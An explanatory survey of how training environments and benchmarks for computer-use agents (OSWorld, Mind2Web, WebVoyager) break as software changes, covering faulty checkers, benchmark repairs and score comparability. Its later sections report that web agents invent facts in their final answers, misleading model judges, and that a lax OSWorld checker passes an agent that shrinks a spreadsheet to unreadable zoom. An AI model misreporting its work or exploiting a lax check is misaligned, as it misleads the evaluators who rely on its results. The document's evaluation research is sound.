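# When the software changes: how training environments and tests for computer-use agents break, and how far the agents carry over between interfaces

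## How computer-use agents are trained and tested, and what can change underneath them

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software to carry out instructions given in ordinary language, such as a request to tidy a spreadsheet or find a hire car. It does this by clicking and typing, running commands, or calling software tools. Developers train and test these agents in environments. An environment consists of the software, a starting state, a set of allowed actions and a checker, which is a program (or sometimes another model) that decides whether the agent did the task. The checker's result is the score in a test and the reward in training.

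Each of those parts was written for a particular version of some software, and software changes. A company redesigns its website, a new release of an office program moves a menu, or a developer renames one of a tool's arguments. People mostly adapt to these changes, but an environment may stop working, or it may keep running and give wrong scores, which is worse because nobody gets an error message.

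### What the agent sees and does

The plainest thing to give a model is a screenshot. The alternative is text: either the page code from which a browser draws a website, or the accessibility tree, an outline of the controls on a screen that exists mainly for the benefit of screen readers. Both run long, so developers usually prune them and number what remains. *SCUBA* (2025), a test on the business software Salesforce, includes an example in which line 2 is a search box and line 7 is a help button, so an agent can refer to "7" without knowing where on the screen the button sits. Some developers combine the two and draw numbered boxes on the screenshot. *ComponentBench* (2026) offers the same tasks as a tree, as a marked screenshot, as bare pixels, and through a browser toolkit that adds page code. (The toolkit also allows up to four actions per turn, so a higher score there need not mean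 that page code is easier to read.)

The actions available to an agent depend on what it sees. An agent that sees only a screenshot has to point to places on the screen. The one in *SCALECUA* (2026) chooses among mouse, keyboard and scroll actions, and gives positions on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, which the environment rescales to the real screen. Other agents type commands into a terminal or write short programs. Some see no screen and work from a list of tools. Each tool has a schema that states its name, purpose and accepted arguments, and the name is part of the interface just as a button is. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives a typical list for a browser, which includes browser_click, browser_type and browser_navigate.

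Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, reviewed 87 agents and suspect that those working from text are more brittle than those working from screen images. Programmers label controls inconsistently or not at all, whereas most applications share visual conventions. That is plausible, but their evidence compares agents built on different models, so it cannot settle the matter.

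### One task from start to finish

In one task from the desktop test *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the agent must fill every blank cell in the range B1:E30 of a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above.

Before the agent starts, a set-up script restores a virtual machine (a simulated computer) from a saved snapshot, copies the spreadsheet onto it and opens the file in LibreOffice Calc. The agent then receives the instruction and its first observation. It might click on a blank cell, type the missing value, look at the new screen and move on to the next blank cell. It might also write a few lines of Python that edit the file directly. The agent keeps observing and acting until it declares that it has finished, declares the task impossible, or runs out of steps. Xie and colleagues allowed fifteen steps in their experiments.

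After that, the environment saves the file if necessary, and the checker opens it. For a task like this one, the checker compares the agent's spreadsheet with a reference file that a person prepared in advance, and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Some checkers also give fractional scores for partly completed work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that inspected the OSWorld tasks one by one, notes that a model is not penalised for reaching the right final state in a way the task's author did not have in mind.

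### Which parts a software update alters

Researchers usually describe an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process. The software is in some state s, which includes every open file and running process. The agent receives an observation o, which shows only part of s, and chooses an action a. A transition function T gives the next state, s′ = T(s, a), and a reward function R scores the outcome between 0 and 1. The agent is a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions given the instruction and what the agent has observed so far.

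The notation helps sort updates by what they change. New colours and icons alter only the observations. A new confirmation window alters T, because the same click now leads to a different state. A renamed tool alters the set of actions. R stays as written, which causes much of the trouble because old checking code now reads a new kind of state. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) explicitly treats each version of a website as a separate environment and keeps the task goals the same across all of them.

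Tasks are tied to particular software versions for mundane reasons. For example, Xie and colleagues built their office tasks on LibreOffice 7.3.7.2, the release that came with the Ubuntu 22.04 operating system.

- **Set-up script.** One of theirs opens a presentation, moves to page five and clicks in the centre of the screen to return to the main view. A welcome window in a later release could absorb that click.
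- **Instruction.** It may mention a menu entry or a product that no longer exists.
- **Observation.** New labels and positions mean that the agent meets screens unlike those it trained on.
- **Action names.** A call to a renamed tool fails, however sensible the agent's intention.
- **Checker.** Some of the checks on the code editor VS Code look up a specific key in its settings file, and would find nothing if a release renamed the key. Epoch AI points to a hotel search whose checker looks for elements at exact positions in TripAdvisor's page code.
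- **Reference answer.** A price or an opening time that was right when somebody wrote it down goes stale.

### Broken tasks, false failures and agents that cannot cope

These ties produce three different faults. The first is a broken task, which no agent can complete because the instruction, the reference answer or the environment is wrong or out of date. The second is a false failure, where the agent did the task but the checker marked it as failed. Epoch AI gives the example of a request for hire cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, where the checker also requires noon as the time on both days. This kind of error can go unnoticed while the website fills in noon by default. The third is an agent that cannot cope with a change, even though the task is still possible, the checker still works and a person would manage.

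Only this last fault is the agent's own. In a table of results, however, all three appear as the same zero.

A step limit can break a task that is still possible in the redesigned software. If a redesign lengthens a task from twelve clicks to seventeen and the environment allows only fifteen steps, an agent that acts one click at a time can't finish it.

Developers try to separate environment failures from agent failures. *Beyond Success and Failure* (2026) reports results on 222 of OSWorld's 369 tasks. It excludes the rest because unreliable network connections and missing files, including an audio recording that one task needed, caused failures unrelated to the agent. It drops two whole categories, Chrome tasks and tasks that span several applications, so the 147 excluded tasks can't be taken as a count of broken ones, and they include some of the most realistic work. *HybridCUA* (2026)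 describes a lighter method. Its training system logs each environment failure with the stage at which it happened, and excludes aborted attempts from learning. This catches crashes but would miss an environment that starts and runs normally while checking for an outdated menu.

### Why the faults weigh more in training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards, and training adjusts the model slightly to make the actions in better-rewarded attempts more likely. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the model attempt the same task several times. Each attempt gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

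Suppose an agent tries the spreadsheet task eight times and gets it right four times. The table gives the advantages when the checker works, when it wrongly rejects one of the four correct attempts, and when the task is broken. (The figures use the sample standard deviation.)

| | Rewards | Correct and accepted | Correct but rejected | Really failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker works | 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | +0.94 | – | −0.94 |
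| One false failure | 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 | +1.21 | −0.72 | −0.72 |
| Broken task | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | – | – | 0 |

With the broken task, every attempt's reward equals the average, so all advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the eight attempts. The false failure does more damage because it lowers the correct attempt's advantage from +0.94 to −0.72, the same value the real failures receive, and training then makes the model less likely to repeat correct behaviour.

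Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?*, recorded a real group of this kind, in which the task was to delete an alarm on a simulated phone. Of eight attempts, six deleted it through an edit sheet, one by a long press, and one failed. A checker that looked only at whether the alarm was gone would have given each of the seven successes +0.354. The researchers deliberately used a narrower checker that accepted only the long press, so the six edit-sheet attempts got −0.354 and the long press got +2.475. If a release added the edit sheet after a checker was written, that checker could penalize the same attempts by accident.

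Over the whole training run, the narrow checker eliminated about four fifths of the benefit of training. The untrained model succeeded on 38.71% of the test tasks, the model trained with the ordinary checker on 51.61%, and the model trained with the narrow one on 41.08%. This result comes from one small model on one simulated phone, and a checker damaged by an update will seldom be this narrow on every task at once, so the figure is better read as a bad case than a typical one.

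If a checker grades a test task wrongly, the score is off by one task, and anyone who kept the agent's final files can fix the checker and grade them again. A wrong grade during training also changes the model, and fixing the checker later does not undo that change.

Most research on faulty checkers concerns mathematics and programming. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 such studies in *Checking the Checkers* and found that wrongful rejections slow early learning and lower the level a model finally reaches. In one of the studies, repairing them raised the final result from 51.82 to 54.46. Random errors mostly delay learning, but errors tied to some feature of the answer can teach the model to avoid that feature. For example, a checker that rejected English answers led a model to reply in Chinese. An outdated checker seems likely to make this second kind of error. It would reject every attempt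 that takes the new route, and so would probably train an agent to take the old route wherever that still exists.

Training methods offer some protection against broken tasks, though they were designed to deal with hard ones. In *ARPO*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had a baseline agent try each task sixteen times and dropped any it never solved. This removes broken tasks along with hard ones, without distinguishing them, and does not catch tasks that break later. When all eight attempts in a group failed, they also swapped in a stored success from earlier in training. This works well while the software stays the same, but after an update the stored success could teach the agent to click where a button used to be.

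### Live software or frozen copies

Anyone who builds an environment must choose between running the agent on live software and giving it a copy that does not change.

Live software is realistic but inconvenient for testing and training agents. *WebHarbor* (2026) found that bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a test on live websites, and that website changes had made 22% of the tasks in another, WebVoyager, out of date. When training scores eight attempts at a task against each other, all eight must start from the same state. If the first attempt cancels a booking on a real account, the second has no booking to cancel. In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) rule out real websites for training because a program cannot set, inspect or reset their state, and because of logins and limits on requests.

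A virtual machine can keep a copy of an old release of a desktop program indefinitely. For websites, Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Weblica*, recorded the traffic between browser and site and replayed it after removing timestamps and session codes that differ on every visit. That works only for sites that yield a stable recording, so they also had a coding model write thousands of artificial websites, though these differ somewhat from real ones. Actions also ran faster on local copies, taking 50 to 150 milliseconds instead of about a second and a half.

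The WebHarbor team rebuilt 153 websites and ran four agents on both the live WebVoyager sites and its copies of them. Every agent scored higher on the copies, by between 4.4 and 18.8 points, but the four ranked in the same order. The team attributes the higher scores to the absence of blocked pages and outdated content. The copies may also be easier because static stand-ins replaced interactive maps and live tickers, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations. This limited evidence suggests that copies can show which agent is better but inflate every agent's score. Copies look more promising for training. From the same starting model, training on the copies led to a score of 81.2% on the live WebVoyager sites, against 74.1% for training on live websites, although the two runs also used different tasks.

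However, a frozen copy becomes outdated as the software people use changes. Its scores stay comparable from year to year but don't reflect this growing gap. A single frozen version also can't test whether an agent copes with change. Many environments mix frozen and live parts. OSWorld, for example, runs fixed releases of its office programs in a virtual machine that is connected to the internet.

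## OSWorld: a desktop test that had to be repaired

In April 2024 Xie and colleagues released OSWorld, a test with 369 tasks on the Ubuntu operating system, which they wrote by drawing on forums, tutorials and video courses. Most are small, everyday computer jobs. In one, the agent must delete the cookies Amazon has saved in the browser. In another, it must find out who has not paid tuition and add their addresses to an email reminder. The software includes Chrome, LibreOffice, the email program Thunderbird, the image editor GIMP and VS Code, and 101 of the tasks need more than one application. Thirty tasks are deliberately impossible, for example because they require a feature the program lacks, and the agent passes these by declaring that they can't be done.

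Researchers usually run only 361 of the tasks. The other eight need Google Drive and may fail to start when the test machine's network address changes, so Xie and colleagues allow people to leave them out.

The human baseline came from computer science students who had not seen the tasks or the software before. They completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of just under two minutes. The best agent at the time, GPT-4 working from the accessibility tree, completed 12.24%.

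Nine authors spent about 1,800 hours building the test, which has 369 short tasks. For every task, two authors who had not written it tried to carry it out, and the team spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks. The checks still missed many problems.

### What had gone wrong by July 2025

Over the next fifteen months, companies using OSWorld on their own agents, including OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Moonshot AI, reported about 300 problems. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group behind the test, describes its response in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). Some ten people worked on the repairs for about two months. If they worked full time, which XLANG Lab does not say, the repairs took more labour than building the test.

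Many of the problems came from websites. The car hire site Rentalcars.com began to load parts of its pages only when a visitor needed them, which breaks a checker that looks for everything in the page code at once. Apple changed the addresses of its product comparison page. Chrome's settings pages also changed address, and a checker that looks for the old address will reject an agent that has opened the right page. In these cases a person could still do the task. The task on speedtest.net, which measures the speed of an internet connection, could no longer be done because the site removed the option to export results as a CSV file.

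Some sites stopped letting agents in. Budget.com, another car hire site, introduced CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors. Connections to the games shop Steam timed out. NBA.com blocked visitors from certain regions, so the same agent could pass a task in one country and fail it in another.

Booking tasks went out of date more predictably. Their dates eventually passed, or the place stopped taking reservations, as happened with a task about Albion Basin.

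One of the faults arose without any change in the software. The task was to copy a screenshot from the desktop to "where my cursor is located" in a document. To put the cursor on the ninth line, the set-up script pressed the "down" key eight times, a hundredth of a second apart. That works only if LibreOffice Writer has finished loading and the cursor starts on the first line. On a slow machine the key presses came too early and the cursor never reached the ninth line. An agent that then pasted the picture at the cursor would have followed the instruction but failed the test. XLANG Lab mentions "seemingly absurd situations" in which scores varied with the speed of the computer.

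Other reports concerned mistakes that had been there from the start. OSWorld listed a request to customise the background of VS Code as impossible because the built-in settings don't allow it, but some agents found an extension that does. Another task asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and the checker accepted only one of two reasonable ways to treat the empty line between them.

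XLANG Lab also complained that most users who found a faulty task had no reason to report it. It said some fixed the task in their own copy, and some changed tasks to get higher scores. So by 2025, two published scores might come from different versions of the test, even though the official version had hardly changed.

### Why the team changed checkers before tasks

The team's policy was to change the checker where it could and the instruction only when it had to. If the instruction and starting files stay the same, the agent faces the same problem and only the marking changes, so old scores keep more of their meaning. But changing the checker can't repair a task that depends on something that no longer exists, such as the export button on speedtest.net.

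For web tasks, the team replaced many checks of page structure with checks of the page's URL. The URL of a car-hire results page, for example, often contains the place and dates, and a website can change its whole layout without changing them. The team also wrote a check that accepts an approximately matching URL. These checks should last longer than the old ones, but not forever, as the Apple example shows.

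To fix problems with dates, the team made the checkers work out relative dates, such as "next month", from the day of the test. It also extended some booking windows from four months to more than eight, which only postpones the problem, and moved the Albion Basin task to another venue, Diamond. For sites that block bots, it routed traffic through proxy servers, gave some tasks a fixed network address, or switched to a different site. One task, for example, moved from the ticket seller SeatGeek to Ticketek.

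The team fixed the set-up script by making the command that opens a file a blocking call, so the script now waits until the file is open. Previously, the command returned while the program was still loading, and the script went on to the next step. The team also adjusted the pauses between steps for different machines and halved the size of the virtual machine's disk image, because LibreOffice had sometimes taken a minute to open on first launch.

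Many checkers became more tolerant. A spreadsheet no longer fails for a missing dollar sign if the number is right, and where an instruction allows several results, the checker can accept a file that matches any of several reference files. The e-book checker used to multiply partial scores and now averages them, so four parts that are each 90% right score 0.9 instead of 0.66. Some document checkers that used to give all or nothing now give partial credit. An agent that produces many nearly correct documents would score higher under this change without doing anything differently.

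The team also labelled each task by how likely its surroundings are to change. OSWorld's documentation rates a task on a local slide show "low", one that uses an old website or a blog "medium", and one that uses a frequently updated site "high". Researchers can use the label to decide which failures to look at first.

The documentation's main example, labeled "medium", shows that a repair can be partial. The agent must save a blog post as a PDF under the default filename. The checker makes its own PDF from the same web address and compares the two, so the reference answer stays up to date if the blogger edits the post. However, the checker looks for the agent's file under a fixed name that includes the post's title. If the blogger changed the title, the default filename would presumably change too, and the checker would not find the file.

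### What Epoch AI found after the repair

Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld after July 2025, when the best agents scored almost 70%. One reviewer inspected every task and another gave a second opinion on a random sample. They estimated that about 10% of tasks still had serious errors, a rate they considered normal for tests of AI models.

Some of these errors were plain mistakes. One task asks for a median price, and its reference answer was 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27. Another asks for films from the "IMDB Top 30 list", but the reviewers could not work out which list that was. In a third, a user asks what to do about a browser that keeps opening funbrain.com. Agents that just answer the question fail, because the checker passes only those that change the settings.

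Some errors also favoured the agent. In one task, a user complains that the cells of a spreadsheet open at 260% zoom are too big. The checker tests only whether the zoom has gone down, so an agent can shrink the sheet to an unreadable 10% and pass. Because of errors like this, one can't correct for the faulty tasks just by adding ten points to a score. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited recorded failures from five tests of web, business and desktop work and also found wrong verdicts.

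About 10% of tasks depended on live data from the internet, and the team had changed about 10% of the instructions since the July repair. Epoch AI also says the July release updated most of the instructions, which is hard to reconcile with XLANG Lab's statement that it changed them only when absolutely necessary. Many changes may have been necessary, since there were about 300 reports for 369 tasks. Even so, old and new scores are less comparable than you would expect from the policy of changing checkers first.

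### A hotel search that depends on exact positions

Epoch AI's example of an especially fragile task asks the agent to find the cheapest hotel in New York City on TripAdvisor for two adults next weekend. The task's checker relies on absolute XPaths.

An XPath identifies an element in the code of a web page. That code is a tree in which the body of the page contains blocks, and the blocks contain smaller blocks, buttons and pieces of text. An absolute XPath gives the whole route from the top of the tree, such as "enter the body, take the second block, then the first block inside that, then the third button". A relative XPath can instead identify an element by a description such as "the button labelled Search", wherever it is in the tree.

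Suppose the agent chooses New York, sets the right dates and number of guests, and sorts the hotels by price. The checker then follows its routes through the page code to look for the expected elements. If TripAdvisor has since added a banner at the top of the page, the block that used to be second is now third, so the route leads to the wrong element or to nothing. The agent fails, even though a person looking at the screen would see the right search.

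Epoch AI says such an update would make the task unsolvable. The agent could still find the hotel, but no attempt could pass. During the repair, XLANG Lab had mentioned TripAdvisor as one of the sites it had trouble accessing, but the task still had this checker when Epoch AI looked.

### Tasks that hardly need the screen

About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, according to Epoch AI. For example, one user wants to force-quit a frozen copy of LibreOffice Writer from the command line, and another wants to install a VS Code extension from a file, which takes one command. In about another 30%, an agent can replace much of the intended clicking with commands and Python scripts. This is particularly easy with spreadsheets. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install two Python packages for handling tables to collect contact details from a set of documents.

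Using a terminal is a good way to use a computer, but it limits what we can learn from an OSWorld score about how an agent would handle redesigned software. An agent that edits spreadsheet files with Python could have the same score as one that clicks through LibreOffice's menus. If LibreOffice moved all its menus, the first agent would hardly be affected, while the second might not find the commands it needs.

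### Scores since the repair

XLANG Lab reran the leading agents and started a new leaderboard when it released the repaired test. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results up to 7 August 2026. The table shows the best result to date at five points in time. Models in the middle column worked from screenshots, without the accessibility tree or a separate channel for running code. The five agent systems in the right-hand column build a larger workflow around one or more models, and all of them could run code.

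| By | Best model from screenshots | Best agent system |
|---|---|---|
| Early August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4: 43.9% | CoACT-1: 60.8% |
| End of October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 62.9% | Agent S3 with GPT-5: 69.9% |
| End of December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 62.9% | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5: 72.6% |
| End of April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B: 80.4% | OpenAPA with Gemini 3.1 Pro: 78.3% |
| 7 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5: 86.0% | Intelligence-Indeed Agent: 90.2% |

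In December 2025 an agent system passed the human score of 72.36% for the first time. The comparison probably favors the agent, because the human score comes from students who took the test in 2024, before the repair. Some of their failures were probably due to faults in the test, and they would presumably do better on the repaired version. XLANG Lab makes the same comparison in its own report, where it equates a score of 60.76% with 84.4% of human performance, although on its website the lab tells users of the latest version to compare their results with the new ones.

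Scores also depend heavily on how many steps the agent is allowed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. The original 12.24% came from a limit of 15 steps, while all the scores in the table come from limits of 100 or more, except Claude Sonnet 4's, which had a limit of 50. The rise from 12% in 2024 to 90% in 2026 therefore includes the effect of allowing more steps.

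Small differences at the top of the leaderboard mean little. The top two entries, Claude Fable 5 and the Intelligence-Indeed Agent, are four points apart, or about 15 of the 361 tasks, and each result comes from a single run. Holo3, which ran twice, had a standard deviation of 2.2 points between its runs. If about 10% of the tasks still have serious errors, that is around 36 tasks, more than twice the gap between the top two. A score of 90.2% may therefore be close to the highest an agent can reach by doing the tasks correctly. Nobody can tell without reviewing the remaining failures, because later changes may have removed some errors and lax checkers will have passed some bad attempts.

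Researchers have begun to look for more informative scores. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides over 300 tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals and uses language models to judge whether an agent met each one. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7% on this test and 83.4% on OSWorld. The score may be lower partly because agents can reach the right result while skipping expected steps, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the OSWorld score was too generous. AI companies are also moving to the successor test, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), whose tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours. OpenAI reported a score on it when it launched GPT-6 Astra.

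### Truer scores or comparable ones

Epoch AI praises the effort to correct errors in OSWorld, but says that continual editing is highly unusual for a test of this kind and makes comparisons over time less meaningful. Suppose an agent passes 180 of 361 tasks, or 49.9%, and the team then fixes 20 tasks that were wrongly scored as failures. The same agent now gets 55.4%. Someone who compares this score with last year's will see an improvement of more than five percentage points, even though the agent hasn't changed.

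XLANG Lab argues that without repairs, faulty tasks would make the scores less reliable each year, and users who patched their own copies would end up with private versions that nobody could compare. The group also sees OSWorld as a source of training signals, and concludes that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined". In training, there is no reason to keep a wrong reward for continuity.

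The answer depends on where a task gets its data. The 10% or so of tasks that use live websites change even if nobody edits them. An agent that searched Rentalcars.com in 2024 and one that searches it in 2026 face different pages, and without repairs the comparison between them gets worse over time. The objection is much stronger for tasks that stay inside the virtual machine. A wrong median price is equally wrong every year, so it lowers every agent's score in the same way and does little harm to comparisons. Correcting it is still worthwhile, but then the old scores must be relabeled or the agents rerun.

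XLANG Lab did this in July 2025, when it renamed the repaired test and reran many of the agents. The later edits are harder to defend, because they changed instructions without a new name, and the same table now lists scores from August 2025 and August 2026. If every instruction change Epoch AI found had turned a certain failure into a certain pass, scores would have risen by about 10 points. The best model working from screenshots gained 42 points in that year. Even allowing for changes Epoch AI didn't count, such as edits to checkers or edits made after its review, most of the gain must come from better agents, although 10 points is easily enough to reorder the top of the leaderboard.

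Another solution is to freeze the test. Inspect Evals, a collection of AI tests that the UK's AI Security Institute helps to maintain, includes its own version of OSWorld. Its developers chose to run the original team's code unmodified to get later improvements automatically, but in March 2026 they fixed their version to one version of that code, so later edits no longer reach it. They also support only 246 of the 369 tasks and by default leave out those that need the internet. Scores on this version should stay comparable for longer, but they cover none of the Chrome tasks because the developers have not installed Chrome in it.

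## Mind2Web: web tasks that expire

Only about a tenth of OSWorld's tasks depend on live data from the internet, but all 2,350 tasks in Mind2Web were written for websites that other people run and redesign. Researchers at Ohio State University released the collection, which covers 137 websites, in June 2023. Later teams rechecked it twice, so it offers unusually good evidence of how fast web tasks go out of date.

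### One recorded path per task

To build the *Mind2Web* dataset, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) paid crowd workers to think up tasks and carry them out in a browser that recorded what they did. The average task took 7.3 actions. For each action, the browser saved the page's code, its appearance, and the element the worker clicked on or typed into.

Mind2Web tests an agent one step at a time on saved pages, so the agent never operates a website. At step four, for example, it receives the task, the saved page and the correct first three actions, and must name the next element and what to do with it. It then gets the saved page for step five, even if its answer was wrong. A step is correct if both the element and the operation are right, and a task is correct only if every step is. On websites that also appeared in its training data, the best model in 2023 got 52.0% of steps right but only 5.2%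 of tasks.

Such a recording contains only the pages the worker visited, so an agent can't explore it. *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a search for top-rated upcoming adventure films on Rotten Tomatoes. If the worker filtered by genre and then sorted the list, an agent that sorts first would end up with the same films. But the recording doesn't include the page its first click leads to, and the checker marks that click as wrong. Deng and colleagues themselves warned about such false failures. *ScribeAgent* (2024) describes another, in which the agent fails because it picks an element nested inside the recorded one, although clicking either would do the same thing.

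The recordings still run exactly as they did in 2023, and researchers still use them. *Why Generate a Click?* (2026), for example, tests agents on about 6,000 recorded steps. But the live websites have changed. Pan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with MindAct, a model trained on the recordings, on 40 tasks. On the saved pages, MindAct got 44.3% of steps right and GPT-4 got 28.4%. On the live websites a year later, MindAct reached 25.5% of the checkpoints and GPT-4 reached 41.1%. MindAct may have learned pages that no longer existed. However, the scoring also changed, and GPT-4 no longer lost points for taking a different but valid route, so the reversal can't be attributed to site changes alone.

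### How fast the tasks expired

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, checked 650 randomly chosen Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were either invalid or had an outdated reference path. Invalid tasks could no longer be done, because the website had changed its structure or removed a feature, or because the task itself had gone out of date. Tasks with an outdated path could still be done by another route. Xue and colleagues don't say how the 47% divides between the two, so the share of tasks that could no longer be done is unclear.

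The re-check appeared in April 2025, about 22 months (1.83 years) after Mind2Web. If the same fraction of the surviving tasks expires every year, that fraction is 1 − 0.53^(1/1.83), or about 29%, and half the tasks would be gone in two years.

The assumption that tasks expire at a steady rate is weak. Tasks that name a date expire on that date, so many of them are lost early, and one redesign can break every task on a website at once. The workers also recorded the tasks some time before the release, so the true interval is longer and the true rate a little lower.

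The table compares this estimate with three others. The last row comes from the change log of Online-Mind2Web, a newer test that Xue and colleagues built after their re-check.

| Tasks | Interval | Losses | Yearly rate if steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 from Mind2Web, none with dates (Pan and colleagues) | about 1 year | 96 expired | 12% |
| 542 in Mind2Web-Live, none with dates (Pan and colleagues) | 3 months | 7 expired, 11 had changed paths | 13% |
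| 650 from Mind2Web, chosen at random (Xue and colleagues) | 22 months | 47% invalid or with outdated paths | 29% |
| 300 in Online-Mind2Web (*Online-Mind2Web*) | 9 months | 49 replaced | 21% |

The two samples without dated tasks have by far the lowest rates, which suggests that passing dates cause much of the expiry. The second row covers only 18 tasks, so I wouldn't rely on it heavily.

Expiry by date is also the easiest kind to prevent. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator* (2025) criticises web tests in which the agent must check whether a restaurant has a table on a fixed day. The company's own test, Navi-Bench, works out dates when the run starts, as OSWorld's repaired checkers do. But its checkers read the chosen date and time from the page code, so a redesign could still break them.

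### Mind2Web-Live and its checkpoints

Pan and colleagues moved 542 of the tasks to live websites in 2024 as Mind2Web-Live. They marked "key nodes", the states that any route to the goal must pass through, and checked for those instead of comparing every click with a recording. The Rotten Tomatoes task has three: reaching the page of upcoming films, filtering by genre and sorting the list. The agent can do the last two in either order. A task has 4.5 key nodes on average, and the agent must reach them all.

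Checks use the page's URL where possible, as many of OSWorld's repaired checkers do. In a Yelp task about parking with free wi-fi, the URL must contain "WiFi.free". If Yelp renamed that filter, an agent that ticked the right box would fail. Some actions don't change the URL, so their checks rely on a particular page element instead. One Steam task requires a click on a link at a set position inside the purchase box, and even a small redesign could move that link.

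To catch such breaks, the team periodically replays its stored recordings and has a person check any that no longer work. Repairing a task took about half as much human effort as annotating it. That is manageable for 542 tasks, but the work is ongoing.

### Online-Mind2Web and its model judge

Xue and colleagues dropped stored checks altogether in Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. They took 167 tasks from Mind2Web unchanged, rewrote another 24 from it, took 34 from Mind2Web-Live and wrote 75 themselves. A task is easy if a person needs at most five steps, medium if they need six to ten, and hard if they need eleven or more.

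A language model decides whether the agent succeeded. The procedure, WebJudge, has three steps:

1. **Key points.** The model reads the task and lists its explicit requirements. For a restaurant search these might be the location and a minimum rating.
2. **Key screenshots.** It describes each screenshot from the attempt and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. Only those rated 3 or higher go forward. Operator, OpenAI's web agent, often produced more than 100 screenshots per task, too many to judge together, while the last one alone might not show a filter the agent had set earlier.
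3. **Verdict.** The model reads the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and answers "success" or "failure".

Under the strict instructions for the verdict, an attempt fails if the user wants something under $50 and the agent filters for under $25. A correct search that finds nothing passes. The judge does not see the agent's final answer, because agents sometimes invent facts that could mislead the judge.

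WebJudge stores no URLs or page positions, so a redesign doesn't break it, but it can misjudge whether an agent completed a task. Its verdicts matched those of human graders about 85% of the time, which leaves around 45 disagreements in 300 tasks. These partly cancel out in the total score, and with o4-mini as judge, the average gap between WebJudge's scores and the human graders' scores was 3.8 points. The gap can be much larger for a single agent. Human graders gave Yutori's first Navigator 78.7%, while WebJudge gave it 64.7%. *StructAgent* (2026) used a similar judge and found that it wrongly failed 14 of 150 attempts and wrongly passed 7.

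*WebRetriever* (2026) introduces a better judge that also reads the requests the browser sends to the website. Its verdicts matched human judgments on 97.0% of attempts by three older agents. Reading those requests makes it easier to tell whether a filter took effect, but it may make the judge depend more on how each website works.

### Why scores fell from 90% to 61%

By early 2025, several developers were reporting success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, a live test of 643 tasks on 15 websites (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024). When humans graded agents on Online-Mind2Web, Operator came first with 61.3%, followed by Claude Computer Use 3.7 with 56.3%. The other four agents scored about 30%. *WebSight* (2025) lists a WebVoyager score of 89.1% for one of those four, Browser Use.

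Changes to websites explain little of this drop. Xue and colleagues had just removed the expired tasks, so the agents faced tasks that people could still do. If anything, expired tasks should have lowered the WebVoyager scores, unless developers left them out, as some did. *WebSight*, for example, used a 50-task subset that excludes outdated tasks.

Easy tasks explain much more. He and colleagues had a language model write most of the WebVoyager tasks, and many need hardly any navigation. To show this, Xue and colleagues built an agent that only runs a Google search and opens one of the results. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks and 22% of a sample of 100 from Online-Mind2Web. People graded the WebVoyager sample, so a lenient model judge can't account for the 51%. Claude Computer Use 3.7 also did much better on the easy tasks in Online-Mind2Web than on the harder ones. It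 solved 90.4% of the easy tasks, while Steel.dev, which collects published scores, lists 49.0% for the medium tasks and 32.4% for the hard ones.

Lenient judging also contributed to the drop in score. WebVoyager's judge sees the agent's final answer, and the paper reported that it agreed with people 85.3% of the time. When Xue and colleagues applied the method to attempts at the new tasks, using GPT-4o, agreement was 73.9%. The judge often passed failed attempts because it accepted claims the agent had made up. Browser Use had relied on this kind of judge for its WebVoyager score. No one seems to have regraded those attempts by hand, so it is unclear how many of the lost points came from judging and how many from harder tasks.

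### Scores in 2026

The best agents now complete almost every task in Online-Mind2Web. Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* lists Hark Handoff at 97.67% (293 tasks) and Yutori's Navigator n1.5 at 97.3% (292 tasks), both graded by humans. Careerflow now does the official human grading, for a fee. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator n1.5* (2026) describes the agent's result as "essentially 'solving' this benchmark".

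Other scores are harder to compare. Müller, in *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, reports 97% for Browser Use, the company he co-founded, graded by a judge the company built. OpenAI reported 92.8% for GPT-5.4 without disclosing how it graded the attempts, while *HyWe* (2026) lists the newer GPT-5.5 at 74.7%. The software around a model also affects its score. On Princeton's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard, GPT-5 scored 42.3% in one set-up and 32.0% in another. Small open models remain far behind. *BrowserForge* (2026) raised one from 29.3% to 38.0% with further training.

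Some leading agents now write code as well as click. Navigator n1.5 can run JavaScript on a page, and Müller says his agent's biggest improvement came from letting it write Python to read page code. As with OSWorld's terminal tasks, a high score from such an agent is weaker evidence that it can find its way around a redesigned screen.

### Whether it is still the same test

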